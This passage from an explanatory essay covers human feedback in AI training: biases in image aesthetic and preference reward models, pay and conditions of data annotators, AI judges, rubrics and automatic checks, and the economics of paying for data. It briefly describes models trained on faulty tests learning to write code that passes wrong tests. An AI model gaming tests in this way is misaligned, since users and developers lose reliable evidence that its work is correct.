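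LAION looked at samples and judged that pictures scoring above 5 were good, while those below were of limited use for training image generators. About 600 million of the 2.37 billion pictures with English captions scored above 5. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, trained its first version on these pictures.

### Checking a well-known account

*Models All The Way Down*, a 2024 investigation by Buschek and Thorp for the research project Knowing Machines, argues that the tastes of a very small group can have an outsized influence on what image generators produce. This is true of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), whose own documentation states that a "handful of users" gave most of the ratings.

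Some of their details don't match LAION's post. They call the 600 million pictures the smallest subset, but LAION lists three smaller ones, of 12 million, 3 million and 625,000. They say that Midjourney, a commercial image service, used the 600 million to fine-tune its model, but LAION names only Stable Diffusion. They also describe the 176,000 SAC examples as the top-scoring ones. LAION says only that SAC had grown to that size, and a model trained only on high-scoring examples would struggle to learn to give low scores.

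Their closing example, a 65-year-old engineer in Wisconsin who reviews photographs on dpchallenge.com, overstates one reviewer's influence. The site's 50 most active reviewers have together written more than 7.5 million reviews, which would be about 14% of AVA's 54 million votes even if AVA included them all. The better point is that 95% of the 41 top reviewers who give a location are in the United States, Canada or Europe.

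### What gets a high score

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a threshold researchers often use to select pictures for fine-tuning. Nearly all of the 177 were oil paintings, watercolours, photographs or Japanese woodblock prints.

| Museum department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
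|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these scores, meaning that the predictor rates the world's art by white, Western taste. But much of the gap seems to be between flat pictures and photographs of objects, a simpler explanation that fits the medians at least as well. European sculpture and furniture score the same as African, American and Oceanian art, and Greek and Roman art scores lowest of all. The effect on a generator could be much the same under either explanation. Stable Diffusion's cut-off of 5 would have discarded more than half of the museum's Islamic art.

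Among paintings, realistic ones scored highest. On WikiArt, an online collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. A cutoff of 5 would have let through most of the Picassos but only about half of the abstract paintings.

In LAION's own data, pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than average to score at least 6.5, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The captions don't affect the score, so something in the pictures must explain the difference. It could be women's looks, or that more of the pictures of women are posed portraits.

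### Choosing between pictures

The second kind of rating comes from people who compare pictures generated from the same written request, or prompt. Three projects supply much of the public data.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website for *Pick-a-Pic* where users typed a prompt, saw two pictures and clicked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The site then replaced the loser with a new picture. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead hired annotators through a data company and trained them with written criteria. The first Human Preference Score used choices copied from a Discord channel run by Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used rankings by hired annotators with no special training in art.

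| Dataset | Who chose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 unpaid volunteers, recruited on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit | 968,965 choices |
| ImageReward | Paid annotators, mostly with a college education | 136,892 pairs |
| Human Preference Score, first version | Discord users | About 25,000 choices |
| Human Preference Score v2 | Hired annotators | About 798,000 choices |

The instructions for judging images also differed. Pick-a-Pic's users chose whatever they personally liked. ImageReward's annotators first rated how well each picture fitted the prompt, how free of flaws it was and whether it was harmless. The instructions for version 2 of the Human Preference Score put image quality ahead of fitting the prompt.

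Each project trained a reward model on the choices, much as developers do for chatbots. Pick-a-Pic's is called PickScore. The simplest way to use such a model is to generate many pictures and keep the one with the highest score. Changing the generator is harder. Ordinary RLHF needs the probability of the finished picture, which is hard to calculate for most image generators because they start from random noise and clean it up over many steps. Xu's team noticed that after about 30 of 40 steps, the score already separates good pictures from bad ones. Their method stops at a random late step, predicts the finished picture, scores it, and works backwards to find the parameter changes that would raise the score. It also mixes in some of the original training so that the generator doesn't over-optimize for the score.

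These datasets are still in use. *FestDPO* (2026) uses both Pick-a-Pic and Human Preference Score v2, and *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) uses LAION's 2022 predictor as a training reward. Votes that photographers cast in contests before 2012 therefore still influence experiments with new generators.

### The case for the scores

Without a filter, a generator would learn from a lot of rubbish. According to Buschek and Thorp, LAION's full collection includes 72 million pictures from a site for sharing PowerPoint slides and 140 million from Shopify, which hosts online shops. Early generators drew extra limbs and ignored parts of the prompt, and people's choices between pictures can teach a model to avoid both faults.

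People tend to like the results. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts and used PickScore to select the best one for each prompt. Judges preferred the selected picture to an ordinary one from the same generator 71% of the time. The judges were the team's friends and colleagues, but the margin is large.

In the same study, LAION's predictor did no better than chance at identifying which of two pictures a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen. It was built to sort web pictures, so it may still be a useful filter, but it ignores the prompt, and a high score from it is poor evidence that a user will be satisfied.

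### Prettier, younger, whiter

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. All were presented as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Even between the two photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. This happened whether they were told to rank by image quality or by aesthetic preference, but the effect was weaker for quality.

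Reward models trained on such choices have the same bias. When the team edited photographs to make faces more attractive, the scores tended to rise, with correlations of 0.64 for PickScore and 0.68 for version 2.1 of the Human Preference Score. The correlation for ImageReward was only 0.30, perhaps because its annotators had stricter criteria. If so, changing the annotators' instructions would be an easy way to reduce the bias, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

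The bias can override an explicit request. The team asked a generator called PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the Human Preference Score. The average attractiveness of the faces, as estimated by software on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. In a separate test, fine-tuning generators on reward scores also made faces younger and more feminine.

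Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same noise adjustment to study race. They found starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and then adjusted it to raise the score. Of the people who had not looked White at the start, software classified 89% as White afterwards with the Human Preference Score and 76% with ImageReward. PickScore instead raised the share of sexualised pictures, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

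Raters' taste can't explain all of this, because CLIP has no preference training and raising its score still turned 36% of the non-White subjects White. The team had also searched for the starting noise, which made it unusual, so any push might have sent the picture back towards the generator's default doctor. But when the team lowered the scores instead, people mostly kept their apparent race, which suggests that the scores push in a particular direction.

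Audits that use generated faces can also mislead. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed only the skin tone in pictures, making it lighter or darker. On AI-generated faces, LAION's predictor gave darker skin clearly higher scores. On 210 real photographs, that difference nearly vanished, and the predictor mainly gave lower scores to any change from the original. Skin tone is only one part of how people judge race, so this result doesn't contradict the one about doctors.

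### Ugly on purpose

Some users want a picture that most people would dislike. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote 300 prompts asking for things such as bad lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. They then checked whether reward models scored a picture that followed the prompt higher than a conventional one that did not.

| Model | Picked the picture that fitted the prompt |
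|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 97% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| Human Preference Score v2.1 | 57% |
| Human Preference Score v3 | 38% |

ImageReward and PickScore were built on models like BLIP and CLIP, which only match pictures to text, so the preference training seems to have taught them to discount what the prompt asked for. Version 3 of the Human Preference Score did worst, and Guo and colleagues point to how its makers collected the data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the makers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Both rules filter out unusual taste. When the prompt described anger, version 3 scored an angry face above a happy one only 19% of the time.

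It also gave about 10,000 real paintings an average of 5.86, which would put them tenth of twelve on its leaderboard of image generators. Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. The comparison is rough because the generators were given different prompts.

Generators trained on these scores can inherit the problem. When asked for an ugly picture, DanceFlux, which was trained partly on the Human Preference Score, produced one no closer to the request than its ordinary output about 64% of the time. A version of Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore followed such prompts about as often as the original did, although its pictures were more polished.

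When a prompt leaves the style open, a company has good reason to please most of its users, and Guo's team accepts that a default may follow the majority. That doesn't justify giving a pretty picture to someone who asked for an ugly one. A company doesn't have to choose, since Google's Nano Banana did well on both kinds of request. Flux Krea, which its makers tuned to their own team's taste to avoid the typical AI look, followed the ugly prompts better than the other Flux models in the test.

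### One taste each

Midjourney has been fairly open about where its house style comes from. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company says its software fills in whatever a prompt leaves out, and that these choices generally reflect the combined preferences and biases of its community.

Midjourney now also lets users train a personal profile by choosing between pairs of pictures. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs 40 ratings to start, is fairly stable by 200 and still improves with 2,000. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) tries something similar with public data, fitting a separate reward to each of Pick-a-Pic's 631 most active users.

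As with chatbot answers, though, users can teach such a profile only the tastes that the pairs on offer let them express.

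## Who is paid to give feedback, and are models replacing them?

Volunteers will pick the nicer of two pictures for free, but few people would spend an afternoon writing a perfect answer about mining finance without pay. AI developers mostly buy such work from data vendors. Reported pay ranges from a few cents a task to more than $100 an hour. AI models now do some of the judging that developers used to pay people to do.

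### From the AI company to the annotator

Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had lost her content marketing work to automation. She answered a LinkedIn advert from the firm Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to the vendor Mercor, where an AI named Melvin interviewed her on camera. Mercor then put her on a project for an AI developer. Her managers called the developer "the client" and never told her who it was.

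The simplest jobs in this chain are sorting pictures and marking things in them. Workers also label audio. A former online tutor told Dzieza about listening to one-minute clips at a tenth of normal speed and noting, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking. Raters read a chatbot's answer, check its facts and score it. Other people write the answers themselves, sometimes with a "reasoning trace" that explains every step as if a chatbot were thinking to itself.

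The most specialised work is setting a task and writing its *rubric*, a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Some developers want rubrics only for requests their model still gets wrong, so workers spend hours looking for these "stumpers". Mercor also has teams of bankers, lawyers or consultants invent a company, such as a mining firm considering building data centres, and write a hundred or more of its documents. A second team then tries to stump a model that has to work within this fictional company.

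Mercor's finances are the best documented. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, with 91% coming from makers of foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table also includes The Information's figures on Handshake, a job site for graduates that moved into AI training. The valuations of Surge AI and Turing come from Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and Scale AI's comes from the Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

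| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | $20 billion (2026) | About 30,000 contractors a week |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion a year, at the rate of spring 2026 | – | – |
| Scale AI | – | Over $29 billion (2025) | Claims over 700,000 graduates |
| Surge AI | – | $25 billion (2025) | – |
| Turing | – | $2.2 billion | – |

Vendors' headcounts can include many people who aren't working in a given week. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* of more than five million experts "in our network getting paid" to train models. If about 30,000 of them work in a given week, that is 0.6% of the network. Mercor says it pays out $4 million a day, or about $930 a week for each of the 30,000. At the average rate Foody has given, $95 an hour, that is about ten hours of work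 a week, so for most people this is a side job or a main job with frequent gaps.

### Fifteen dollars an hour

Much of the work in the United States pays far less. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's 2025 report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

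The $15 an hour also excludes a lot of unpaid waiting. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid earns about $11.80 an hour overall. Workers also complained of unpaid training, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not had enough training for.

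More than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, which matters for the models as well. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) retells a Guardian report on people who rated Google's AI answers through a contractor, GlobalLogic. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Another, Rachael Sawyer, flagged violent and sexual material, which her job description had never mentioned.

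The union wants to organise these workers, and people with grievances are probably more likely to fill in its survey. Even with a random sample of 160, some of the percentages would be uncertain by about eight points either way. So the survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting is common, but weaker evidence of how common it is. Respondents also liked some things about the jobs, mainly that they are flexible and accessible.

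### Crime scenes for a few cents

*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an October 2025 AFP report carried by Dawn, covers annotators in Kenya and Colombia. Ephantus Kanyugi, who has labelled images in Kenya since 2018, described days of looking at dead bodies. Annotators had to zoom in on wounds and outline them so that a model could learn to write autopsy reports. Kanyugi said nobody offered them mental health support. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, works for five platforms at once and earns between 5 and 25 cents a task.

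AFP also reports that Remotasks, which belongs to Scale AI, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale told AFP that its hourly rates match or beat the minimum wage wherever it operates. The two statements can't both be true of the same tasks. One possible explanation is that Scale bases its hourly rates on the time it expects a task to take, so workers who take longer or have work rejected earn less.

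Scale said that it always warns workers in advance about disturbing material, lets them stop whenever they choose, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. Workers suing the company in the United States say these safeguards were inadequate and describe having to talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. The right to stop is also less useful to workers paid by the task, because they lose pay when they stop.

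In the Data Workers' Inquiry, nineteen workers in countries including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Brazil studied their own workplaces with their colleagues and published the results as reports, comics and films. Several of the Kenyan inquiries concern psychological harm among content moderators. Michael Geoffrey Asia writes about workers who chat with users who think they are talking to a machine, and James Mojez Oyange writes about tasks in which workers submit pictures of parts of their bodies, such as their feet. Mophat Okinyi describes how Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Alexis Chávez explains that Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site that supplied ImageNet's labellers, pays some workers in gift cards.

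These accounts show what can happen but not how often. Fuentes made one of the inquiry's films, and Kanyugi is vice-president of a labellers' association that works with the inquiry, so AFP and the inquiry partly draw on the same group of active, organised workers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has interviewed data workers in 30 countries, told AFP that most are between 18 and 30, live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education.

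Some people take the work because they have no better option. Roukaya al-Hammada's inquiry among Syrian refugees in Lebanon is titled "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks". Their lack of better options is a reason to want better conditions for them, and to worry about what happens when an account closes overnight.

### Lawyers, doctors and screenwriters

Companies increasingly pay professionals to teach models their occupations. In July 2026 Mercor was offering experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to check how a model builds portfolios and plans for retirement, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026). Other listings were for a physicist who specialises in general relativity and a doctor who knows Rwanda's primary care system.

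For someone out of work, this can be a good job. Katya enjoyed her first project and said it was "like having a real job". Mercor put the project on hold two days after she started and cancelled it within a week or so. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands rose, deadlines shrank and pay fell. They were not a random sample, and satisfied contractors have less reason to risk talking to a journalist, but the pattern is consistent across professions.

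Monitoring software can also lead contractors to work unpaid. Mercor has contractors install a program called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers and can lead to pay deductions for "unproductive" time. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris feared being dropped for working too slowly, and so began turning the software off and finishing tasks without pay. The companies say they need the software to count hours accurately and to stop people from cheating with AI.

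*I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by another television worker, describes a project that was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week. The writer got ten hours a week for two weeks, about an eighth of the work expected, before the project ended one morning without notice. Mercor responds to complaints about hours by saying that contractors "choose when and how much to work". They can turn work down, but they can't choose to work when there are no tasks. Katya describes colleagues who rushed at each new batch "like piranhas".

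Contractors are also bound to secrecy. A Mercor agreement lets them name their field and say they help improve models for a top AI lab, but little else. Some are so nervous about the secrecy rules that they invent code names for projects that already have them. Secrecy protects the client's plans, and also makes it harder for workers to compare pay rates or find out what their answers are used for.

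Many of these workers know they may be training a replacement. In the union's survey, 52% thought they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% thought they were training it to replace themselves. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech therapist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing, said the model learned from her corrections within about a week and no longer needed them. But a model that stops making one mistake can't necessarily do a person's whole job, and neither the survey nor the interviews can show how many jobs this training will remove.

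### Letting a model do the judging

Developers have three main ways to get feedback without asking a person about each answer.

An *AI judge*, a language model that compares or scores answers, can supply the choices that train a reward model, as it did for some of the public preference datasets discussed earlier. It works in seconds and without fatigue, but it has its own biases and often picks a more polished answer over a corrected one.

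Developers can give an AI judge written principles to follow. In 2022 Anthropic introduced one such method, *constitutional AI*. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle, such as avoiding help with crime, and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewrites. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and a reward model learns from those comparisons. In the original version, AI judged harmlessness while people still judged helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, so a few writers made decisions that many annotators would otherwise have shared.

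The third way is to use tasks where a computer can check the result, so people don't have to. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a program that sorts a list of dates, and four pass the tests. A pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, so the average is 0.4. A common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, which gives +0.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a failure. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely. Dzieza credits automatic checks with making models really competent at programming, at a time when training on people's grades mostly produced chatbots that sounded clever.

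If a model's ten attempts at a task all pass or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. It learns only from tasks it solves some of the time, and as it improves, it begins to solve those every time. This helps explain why developers keep paying for harder tasks.

People also have to write the tests, and tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, scores models by running tests. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using it, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). If the checkers picked problems that already looked suspicious, the share in the full set would be lower. Still, a model trained on a faulty test learns to write code that passes it, even where the test is wrong.

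Most professional work can't be checked by running a test, and rubrics are an attempt to create one. If a tenant asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit because the carpet is worn, a lawyer writing the rubric might give 3 points for explaining that tenants don't usually pay for ordinary wear, 2 for asking where the tenant lives, since the rules differ, and 1 for suggesting a written request. An answer that does the first and last gets 4 out of 6. The lawyer may need hours to write the rubric, but an AI judge can then apply it to thousands of answers. Partial marks also help with hard tasks, because ten imperfect answers will probably get different scores, and the model can learn from the differences.

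Human judgement still contributes to the score, but it comes earlier and from fewer people. The same is true of simulated offices in which a model can practise. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, mentions researchers who think these environments could replace human feedback in some settings. Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that builds them, in 2026. But professionals working 16-hour days produced the imaginary mining firm's emails and forecasts.

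### People against GPT-5.2

For simple labels, a model can replace the annotator more completely. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared model and human annotators on comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties. The aim was to train a small classifier to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. A comment counted as hostile only if the annotator answered yes to two questions: does it refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively?

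Six people recruited online labelled 5,000 comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the same questions about all 25,974 comments that another model had identified as about immigration. The team set aside 1,200 comments that several people had labelled, mostly for testing, and trained classifiers on the rest.

| | Labels from people | Labels from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training comments | 3,800 | 24,774 |
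| Cost of labels | $316 | $28 |
| Cost per label | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |

Compared with classifiers trained on human labels, those trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better, and those trained on labels from Qwen3.5, a model anyone can download and run, did at least as well.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 judges a comment better than a person does, because it supplied more than six times as many labels, and quantity can make up for quality. In the main round, each person also had only three hours for about 1,100 comments, or ten seconds per comment, so slower and better-paid annotators might have done better against the model. A company with a fixed budget may still choose based on the cost per label. Using a model also spares people from reading the abuse.

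The set-up had a large effect. When the team asked GPT-5.2 one question instead of two, the share of comments it called hostile rose from 21.8% to 30.2%. Most of the AI variants also flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. A platform that switched to a cheaper AI annotator could therefore remove more political opinion without changing its rules.

People kept one role throughout, which was to set the standard for the final test by majority vote. That standard was imperfect because they agreed with each other only moderately, but an outside expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with the majority on 88% of them. Without the human labels, Hakimi and colleagues would have had no independent way to notice that one question worked worse than two.

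### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Some of the feedback that developers buy as human comes from models. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail expert, had to write requests that a model would fail at. Mercor cut her target time from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the request harder, and had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-generated.

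All the data companies forbid this, and their employees told Dzieza that screening out AI text is a constant battle. That suggests the practice is common, but neither their remark nor one worker's story tells us the rate. The retail expert's last step shows why detection is difficult.

Annotators' use of chatbots matters more for some tasks than for others. A question meant to stump a model is still useful if a chatbot helped write it, because the developer can check whether the model fails. But if an annotator pastes two answers into ChatGPT and copies its choice, the developer has paid human rates for an AI's judgment and may mistake ChatGPT's choices for the public's preferences. Shorter deadlines probably make annotators rely on chatbots more, so vendors that impose them can lower the quality of the data they sell.

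### More money, and perhaps fewer people

Companies have been cutting generalist workers. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Scale had cut a team of generalist contractors in October, and that Elon Musk's xAI had dropped more than 500 data labellers in September to favour specialists. Models can now do much of the routine sorting of text and pictures, and computers check code. Experts now set tasks, write rubrics and find the mistakes that remain.

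General work hasn't disappeared, however. In late 2025 about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project early and invited them to a new one that paid $16 an hour for the same work. People may still have been doing this work because they were better at it than models, or because $16 an hour was cheap enough to keep using them.

Total spending is rising steeply. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue was $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion in October 2026. Mercor and Handshake together now take in about as much as the $3.8 billion that one consultancy estimated for the whole data-labelling market in 2024. *The invisible labor of AI*, an entry on the Online Journalism Awards website, mentions an estimated $10 billion a year for data and workers, which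 is too large for Mercor alone and presumably covers the industry. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American vendors, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

This growth in spending suggests that AI feedback isn't simply replacing human feedback, but it is a poor guide to how many people have work. Zhidongxi reports that Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, so the growth reaches workers, but at much higher hourly rates than before. A million dollars pays for about 67,000 hours at $15 an hour, or 10,500 hours at $95. Developers could therefore spend six times as much without paying for more hours of human work.

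Demand could also shrink quickly, since about half a dozen companies buy most of this data in bulk. Huxiu reports that developers have begun training models with and without purchased data to test whether it improves them, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data is bad.

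## What is the data worth, and can the people who make it bargain?

A developer can estimate what a purchased dataset is worth, and how much to pay the vendor, by training one model with it and another without it. Users who rate answers or point out mistakes get no such estimate and no offer of payment. Some economists think that users should be paid too, and that they will have to organise to get paid.

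### The case for treating data as labour

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argue that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whoever collects it. They would treat it as labour, which belongs to the person who supplies it and earns that person a return. Their argument has roughly seven steps:

1. Machine learning systems learn from examples of people doing things, so people's data is an input to production, like computers or engineers' work.
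2. Users supply much of it without pay because of how the internet economy grew up. Start-ups gave services away to attract users, and Google and then Facebook made money from advertising aimed with users' data. People were used to this exchange before their data had much value for AI.
3. A free service is a poor incentive, because everyone gets it whatever they contribute. Companies therefore coax labels out of people through systems such as reCAPTCHA, or hire crowd workers who lack context, while the people who know most about a task have little reason to help.
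4. The lack of pay also concentrates the gains. Labour has traditionally received 60–70% of income, and the team's rough estimates for the largest technology companies were a small fraction of that.
5. Users' data accounts for more than a negligible share of what the digital economy produces.
6. A few very large buyers can hold the price down, and they profit from users not knowing that their data has a price.
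7. The market will therefore not correct itself, and users need help from rival companies, a union or the government.

The sixth step relies on the theory of *monopsony*, a market with one dominant buyer. Suppose a 1% rise in pay brings in ε% more work. In the standard model, the buyer makes the most profit by paying ε ÷ (1 + ε) of what an extra hour of work is worth to it. If ε is 4, workers get 80% of that value, and if ε is 0.5, they get a third. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which pay was varied at random and ε was well below 1. In their own unfinished research on a programme that gives people loyalty points for searching with Microsoft's Bing, ε was even lower.

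These low numbers support the sixth step but weaken the third. If people hardly respond to pay, paying them will not bring in much more data. Bing's users presumably search when they need to find something, whether or not they earn points. Pay might affect the quality of data more than the quantity, but neither result measures that. On this evidence, fairness is a stronger argument for paying users than productivity is.

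### Why pay for something that costs nothing to give?

One person's data adds almost nothing to a large collection. Suppose a company averages a million ratings to estimate how much users like short answers. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so deleting one rating raises the error by about 0.00005%. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues accept that returns fall steeply when the aim is to estimate one fixed quantity, but they argue that more data also makes harder tasks possible, so the returns to data in general may fall slowly or even rise. This is a good defence of the fifth step, but it doesn't help a single user who asks for money, because the company can easily do without her data.

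The comparison with labour is also flawed because many companies can use the same data at once, whereas an annotator can't spend the same hour working for two. Economists call this property of data *nonrivalry*. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, model it and find that giving consumers ownership of their data leads to a result close to the best possible one. Suppose a driver's records are worth $10 to each of five carmakers. The carmaker that collected them may keep them to itself for fear that a rival will build a better product, so society gets $10 of value out of a possible $50. If the driver owned the records, she could sell them to all five, provided the price made up for her loss of privacy. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusion depends on how they define data and rivalry.

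People may also earn very little from owning their data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that competition pushes a price down towards the cost of producing one more unit, and another copy of a file costs almost nothing. In the example, the first carmaker to buy the driver's records could sell copies for less than she charges. Societies have kept the price of information above zero with copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopolies, but these do little for a person who wants to sell their chatbot conversations.

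Users also get a free service in return for their data. The judge in the Gmail case made a similar point. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues agree that this is a form of barter and that users gain a great deal from it, but they object that a user who carefully corrects a translation gets the same service as one who contributes nothing. This shows that the barter is inefficient. To show that it is unfair, they would need to compare the value of the data with the value of the service. Barter is a weaker defence when the user pays for a subscription and the company still trains on her data.

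Payment could also make the data worse. Someone who earns a cent for every thumbs-up has a reason to click on answers she hasn't read, and her click no longer shows that she liked the answer. Paid annotation already has this problem, since some annotators rush or have a chatbot do the job. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues want to pay for each contribution according to how much it improves the model, and suggest that a union could certify quality. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect people to supply better data when they have a stake in the gains. Both ideas are plausible, but paying by value requires someone to measure how much each contribution improves the model.

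### Three ways to put a price on data

Suppose three people each spend an hour supplying training photographs to the company with the dog album. Dina and Emil supply pictures of Labradors, and Farah supplies pictures of poodles. The app's revenue depends on whose pictures it learns from.

| Photographs used | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| Dina's, Emil's or both | $60 |
| Farah's only | $30 |
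| Farah's, plus Dina's, Emil's or both | $120 |

Labradors and poodles together earn more than the sum of the two, because customers want an app that handles most dogs.

*Replacement cost* is what the company would have to pay to have the data made again. At $15 an hour, each person's pictures are worth $15. This method is easy to apply, but it ignores how useful the pictures are, so an hour spent taking useless pictures would also be worth $15.

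*Marginal contribution* is what the company would lose without one person's data. It would lose $60 without Farah's data. It would lose nothing if only Dina or only Emil left, because it would still have the other's Labradors. So Dina and Emil each have a marginal contribution of $0, although the company would lose $90 if both left.

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by averaging. Each person's credit is the revenue that he or she adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the three could join one at a time.

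| Order of joining | Dina adds | Emil adds | Farah adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina, Emil, Farah | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Dina, Farah, Emil | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Emil, Dina, Farah | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Emil, Farah, Dina | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Farah, Dina, Emil | $90 | $0 | $30 |
| Farah, Emil, Dina | $0 | $90 | $30 |
| Average | $35 | $35 | $50 |

The three averages add up to the full $120. Dina and Emil contribute the same thing, so they get the same amount, and Farah gets more because nobody else has poodles.

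The result depends on who counts as a contributor. The pictures earn nothing without the company's software and computers, so if the company is counted as a fourth member, any group without it earns $0. The company's Shapley value is then $67.50, and the three photographers share the other $52.50. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues concede that users don't create data entirely by themselves, since firms have to track, record and organise it.

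The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of people grows, because the company would have to train a model for each group they could form. Three people can form seven groups, and thirty can form more than a billion.

### What would it cost to write the web again?

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, explain that even an example's marginal contribution to a large language model is impractical to measure exactly, because doing so means training a new model without the example. Many of the approximations researchers have developed still require too much computation at this scale. Methods that need less computation compare a model's output with its training texts for similarity, but they are probably not accurate enough to decide anyone's pay.

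Kandpal and Raffel instead estimated replacement cost, which is what it would cost to pay people to write as much text as each model was trained on. They did this for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost about $2.14 and a novel about $150. They compared each model's total with an estimate of what the model cost to train, including hardware, energy and, for some models, staff.

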